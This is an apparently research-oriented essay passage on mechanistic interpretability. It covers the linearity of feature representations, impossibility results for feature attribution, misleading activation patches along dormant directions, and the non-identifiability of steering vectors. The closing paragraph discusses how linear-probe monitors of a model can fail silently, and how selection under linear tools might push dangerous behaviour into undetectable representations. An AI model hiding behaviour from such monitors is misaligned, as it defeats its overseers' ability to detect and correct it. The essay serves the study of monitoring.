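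One commenter asked what was supposed to be linear in what. Another said the conclusion did not follow from the evidence and suggested testing linearity directly by adding two inputs and checking whether their outputs also add. Millidge replied that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear. Millidge's claim is that a nonlinear encoder turns the input into features that can be added and scaled, and a nonlinear decoder turns the result into a sensible output. Millidge guessed that feature representations are about 90% linear, but called the number uncalibrated.

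The clarified claim is easier to defend but implies less control over the model. If the decoder is nonlinear, doubling a feature needn't double its effect, and the plateaus in language models show that pushing an activation can have almost no effect until the activation crosses a boundary.

Commenters also cited two studies against the argument. In one, on concept erasure, removing a concept with one nonlinear method left it recoverable with others, so part of the encoding was nonlinear. The other found that the neural tangent kernel of realistic networks keeps changing during training, which undermines one of Millidge's reasons for expecting linearity, that large networks stay close to their initial weights. Millidge largely accepted this point.

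Millidge also raised what may be the most serious objection, that people might find linear structure only because they can't perceive any other kind. Listing successes doesn't rule this out, because it leaves out the failures. Hernandez and colleagues counted failures too, and their linear maps worked well for only about half of the relations they tested.

### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of a network might have to pass three tests:

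- It predicts what happens under changes that nobody has made yet.
- It holds beyond the input it was fitted on.
- It names the parts of the network that do the work.

The frozen linear form fails the first two tests unless the experimenter also freezes the gates. A linear fit can pass both perfectly and still fail the third.

Suppose a network scores film reviews. Two of its neurons, p and q, both count the positive words, so they are equal on every review. The next layer computes the score as 2q. If someone fits a linear formula for the score to the two neurons, 2p, 2q and p + q all fit equally well, and a standard method that keeps the weights small returns p + q. This formula gives the right score for every review, including new ones, but it attributes half the score to p, which the network doesn't use. If a review has three positive words, the score is 6. Setting p to 0 leaves the score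 at 6, but the formula predicts that it will fall to 3.

Testing on more reviews would never reveal the mistake. To find it, we would have to change p or q inside the network without changing the other. The strength of a successful prediction as evidence therefore depends on which kinds of change it covers. Computing the gradient would have helped here, because the derivative of the score with respect to p is zero.

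### The older debate about explaining predictions

Researchers had a similar debate about explanations based on a model's inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 to "explain the predictions of any classifier in an interpretable and faithful manner" (quoted in Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*). LIME's linear fit is supposed to answer questions such as whether a higher income would have helped a loan applicant.

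Two later methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, became popular partly because they satisfy appealing axioms. One, completeness, requires the contributions of all the features to add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline set of reference inputs. The other, linearity, requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

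Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these axioms don't help with the loan applicant's question. Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways the output varies with one feature within some distance of the input, for instance whether it rises or falls. The user decides from the feature's contribution alone. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the chances of recognizing each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all models that show it. Then

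sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

For example, take the models x and 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so completeness gives the feature a contribution of 1 in each. But at x = 1 the first model has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1. The contribution depends on the model's output at the distant baseline, while the question is about its behavior near x = 1.

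The theorem has two main assumptions. Part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, plain gradients or LIME, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is enough to answer the question for small enough changes. Querying the model repeatedly also avoids the limitation. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too fast, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of cases where the pixels matter, without false alarms. The theorem also doesn't rule out using integrated gradients to estimate a patch's effect, because the patched activation is then the baseline and the experimenter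 wants to know the difference between the original and patched outputs.

The theorem is about the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were also close to chance on images.

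*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving each feature its own score fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. Scoring groups of features together avoids the problem.

Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to the gradient itself. They assume that someone already knows the model's prediction at a point and the class of functions the model belongs to. They call an explanation informative if adding it to the prediction leaves a less complex set of possible functions, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. If the class contains all differentiable functions, the gradient at one point isn't informative, because a function with any given gradient there can still do almost anything a tiny distance away.

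This is compatible with the earlier result supporting the gradient. The gradient is accurate for small enough changes, but it doesn't show how small they have to be. Günther and colleagues find that it becomes informative when the functions in the class have limited slopes and curvatures, or when the explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. A linearity radius provides much the same information. The class of all differentiable functions is also far larger than the set of functions training produces, so their result shows what a gradient can't establish alone, and measurements of curvature can provide some of the missing information.

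### Interventions that succeed by another route

Experimenters can change a network's internal parts directly, which would have shown that the neuron in the film-review example was unused. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a successful intervention can also lead experimenters to the wrong part. They study patches along one direction v, which replace only the activation's component along v with its value from another run.

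Suppose a network turns its input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output is x, and all of it comes through h₃, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero. If x is 1 and an experimenter patches in h₃ from a run where x is 5, the output changes to 5, matching the output of that run.

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives a perfect result, although the network never uses h₁ or h₂ on any real input. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works because h₁ differs between the runs and h₂ can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call directions like h₁ disconnected and directions like h₂ dormant.

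They expect this to be common in MLP blocks, where many directions have no effect on the output of the second matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, this matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 input dimensions have no effect. For the indirect-object task, they searched for directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patches change the output as intended. DAS found one in an MLP block that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this block hardly contributes to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and that direction passed further checks.

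Makelov and colleagues also show that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, a popular way to change a fact a model has learned. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even if the edited weights don't store the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. If this explanation is right, the success of these edits, which Millidge counted as evidence of linearity, reveals little about how the model normally recalls the fact.

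In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues check a direction by patching along only the part of it that affects the next matrix's output. If the effect mostly disappears, they consider the direction illusory. But in the toy network, the genuine direction, h₃, fails this check, because the output rises only to 1.8 instead of 5. The misleading direction does better on the same check, giving 2.6.

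This objection depends on leaving the remaining part of the vector shorter than the original, as Wu and colleagues do. They note that the original code rescales it to full length, which they expect to make the problem worse. In the toy network, however, rescaling brings the output to exactly 5 for both directions, because the network's single output number depends on only one direction. We therefore can't tell from the toy network how well the rescaled check works in GPT-2, where the next matrix's output depends on hundreds of directions.

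Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. In GPT-2's MLP blocks, patches along the learned direction switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the relative drop in the difference between the two names' logits, which was 46.7% in the same setting. That measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the remaining probability on the other name, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair, so the direction might not work for any other pair.

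The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches in the residual stream switched the answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for patches in the MLP block. The MLP result could have misled someone who scored patches only by logit differences, which is common, but not someone who required the answer to change. Another check is whether activations normally vary along the direction and whether later layers respond to that variation.

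### Different vectors with the same effect

A related problem with steering is that many vectors can produce the same result. To first order, a push d changes a score by g·d, where g is the score's gradient, so all pushes with the same dot product with g have the same effect on the score. Suppose g is (½, ½, ½, ½). A push of length 1 along g raises the score by 1, and so does a push of length 2 along any of the four axes, even though the axes are at right angles to each other.

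In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a stronger claim about the whole output. If J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits and Jv₀ = 0, then to first order, the steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect on every logit, and no experiment on the output could distinguish them.

The argument works only if such a v₀ exists. A model has more logits than activation entries, so J might not map any direction exactly to zero. J also changes with the prompt, so it would have to map the same v₀ to zero for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath look for inert directions in the activations instead of in J. Over 200 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can't vary around their average in more than 199 dimensions. And a direction along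 which activations don't vary may be dormant, in which case a push along it can still change the output.

They also tested steering in Llama and Qwen2.5-3B for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector and measured the change in trait scores with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Cohen's d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. Vectors from a different extraction method also gave similar scores, though some pointed in very different directions.

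In one case the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in roughly opposite directions. Both may steer well, but they would also score alike if neither had much effect. In a further test, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on the kind of prompts used to extract the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these values to noisier classifiers, but more noise increases the spread and should make Cohen's d smaller.

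Their logit measurements contradict the stronger claim. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.7, and adding a random vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. To first order, a vector that J maps to zero wouldn't have moved them. Across the five traits, the random vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that adding the vector changes the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one does, but replacement also removes the effect of steering. For formality in Llama, removing an effect of 119 and adding an unrelated effect of 64 should move the logits by √(119² + 64²), or about 135, and they measured 137. The added vectors therefore affected the logits as any other random vectors would.

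There is good evidence that trait scores can't identify a single direction. This fits Braun's finding that different types of prompt produce different vectors that steer about equally well. But vectors that match on one trait can still affect the rest of the output differently.

### Control without an explanation

If engineers can measure the result they want and check for side effects, they can choose a method by testing it, without knowing whether a linear approximation explains the model. In the unlearning benchmark, the push that worked was far outside the linearity radius. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* recommends that papers on steering report the radius next to the size of the push, so that readers can see whether a linear account supports the result or only testing does. Venkatesh and Kurapath likewise regard steering as effective, and limit their criticism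 to what it reveals about representations.

The case against relying on control alone is that tests cover only what people thought to measure. Two vectors with the same politeness score may differ in their effect on something nobody scored, and a vector that works on the tested prompts may fail on others. Some uses also require an explanation. Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation, and being able to change the decision wouldn't satisfy that right.

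An explanation matters most when a method monitors a model without changing it, as a lie detector would. In the film-review network, an engineer who tried to lower the score by setting p to 0 would notice immediately that nothing happened. A monitor that reads p would match the score on every review until further training made p and q differ, and then it would give wrong readings without warning. Millidge worries about a similar failure, in which selecting models that appear safe when tested with linear tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that those tools can't detect.
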